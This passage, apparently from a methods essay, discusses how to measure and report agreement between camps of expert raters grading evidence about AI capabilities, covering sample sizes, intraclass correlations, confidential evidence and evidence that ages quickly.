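Many studies would report only the first row, which doesn't distinguish the two situations, even though they need different remedies. If one camp is stricter, the panel can agree on what "moderate" means, or a reader can raise that camp's grades by one level. If the camps disagree about the claims themselves, no such adjustment helps, and they would have to go through the evidence one claim at a time.

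### Are 25 claims enough?

Twenty-five claims are enough to distinguish these two situations, but not to measure the disagreement precisely. With ten raters per camp, we would expect the two camps' average grades to have a correlation of about 0.32 in the first situation and 0.94 in the second. The usual formula gives 95% confidence intervals of roughly −0.09 to 0.64 and 0.87 to 0.98, which don't overlap. But the first interval is so wide that a result of 0.32 could mean the camps' opinions are unrelated or fairly similar.

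With only ten claims, the number of exercises that Berkman and colleagues used, the first interval would run from −0.39 to 0.79. With 50 claims, it would shrink to 0.05 to 0.55. Doubling the number of raters to 40 and keeping 25 claims would hardly change it, because most of the uncertainty comes from which claims happened to be in the study. A researcher with money for more ratings should therefore spend it on claims first. (These intervals are rough, since the formula assumes a random sample of claims and a smooth scale instead of four grades.)

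### What should a divided panel report?

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has a mandate to document both scientific consensus and disagreement. The panel states in its preliminary report that the report represents a broad consensus and that no member has to endorse every point. This is a reasonable approach for a panel of 40 people, but readers can't learn from the statement which points the members disputed or whether the same members were always on one side.

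A panel that has collected independent ratings should report the single-rater ICC within each camp, because one camp may be much more united than the other. It should also report the correlation between the camps' average grades, and the ICC for the whole panel for both absolute agreement and consistency. If it also reports the reliability of the average, it should state how many raters from each camp were included. These figures should come from the ratings made before discussion, with those from later ratings beside them.

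Coefficients summarise all the claims together, so each claim also needs its own distribution of grades, split by camp. Suppose five raters grade one claim as high and five grade it as low, while all ten grade another claim as moderate. Both claims have an average grade of moderate. A decision-maker might accept the rating of the second claim and ask for more research on the first, but would need the distributions to tell them apart.

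### Three objections

#### The evidence ages quickly

Uuk's team searched for studies up to August 2025 and published its assessment in October 2026, so its grades describe models from mid-2025 or earlier and may not apply to current ones. Any panel that works carefully will have a similar delay. According to the United Nations' panel, policymakers need evidence before they decide, but by the time it exists it may be too late.

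Obsolete evidence is less of a problem for a reliability study, because the study measures the raters. If two camps of raters read a file from 2026 very differently, that will still be informative in 2028, when the models in the file are obsolete. Hindsight is a greater danger, because raters who know what newer models can do may grade an old file by what happened next. Using files with recent closing dates reduces this risk. So does using claims about named versions of a model, because later releases can't make those claims false.

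The researcher could also update the files for about five claims a year later and ask the same people to rate them again. If both camps raised or lowered their grades together, the new evidence would be affecting their ratings in the same way, even if a gap remained between them. The United Nations (2026) expects its panel's first comprehensive report in 2027, and the panel also plans shorter briefs on particular subjects. The panel could re-rate the affected claims with each brief and date every grade.

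#### Some of the evidence is confidential

AI developers keep many test results confidential, sometimes for good reasons, such as to avoid publishing instructions for an attack. A panel that sees only public evidence might therefore rate the certainty of a claim as low when a company has excellent data on it. But confidential evidence isn't necessarily better. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that economic incentives may bias what companies collect about their own systems, so the files should record who ran each test and who paid for it.

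If a company cooperates, researchers can measure how much access to its confidential evidence changes the grades. Everyone rates the public files first. Then half of the raters in each camp, chosen at random, sign a confidentiality agreement and receive an extra, confidential file, while the others spend the same time rereading the public files. If grades change much more among raters who saw the confidential file, public ratings on that subject are a poor guide. If they change only in one camp, the camps probably differ in how far they trust the company. In either case, the researchers can publish the grades without the confidential material, but outsiders could not check the reasons for them.

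Without such cooperation, the study can still use public evidence. It would then measure agreement on the evidence that most regulators and outside experts can read and often have to rely on.

#### Nearly everything might be "low"

The third objection is the strongest, because Uuk's results look like an early case of it. Uuk and colleagues think high external validity may be impossible under responsible research practices for the most dangerous abilities. Nobody should let a model really try to escape to get realistic data, for example. Under any scheme that marks down artificial tests, the claims people worry about most may therefore never rise above low certainty.

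Kappa would be of little use for such ratings, and an ICC would have the same problem. If the variance between claims in the split panel fell from 0.50 to 0.10 and nothing else changed, the single-rater ICC would fall from 0.48 to 0.10 / 0.65 = 0.15.

The study should include a few well-supported claims, because a panel should be able to recognise good evidence. But adding many just to raise the reliability coefficients would make the task easier than the panel's real work.

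Asking raters for finer distinctions would be more useful. They could score each claim from 0 to 100 as well as grading it, which would separate a "low" claim that was nearly "moderate" from one that was nearly "very low". Or they could compare two claims at a time and say which has the better evidence. Twenty-five claims make 300 pairs, too many for one person, but each rater could judge the same random 60. Two raters who guessed would agree on about half of these pairs, even if all the evidence was poor. If raters from opposite camps agreed on 80%, they would share a good deal of judgment that the four grades were too coarse to show. If they agreed on only 50%, they would have no common view of which claims had better evidence, even though they had graded them all "low".
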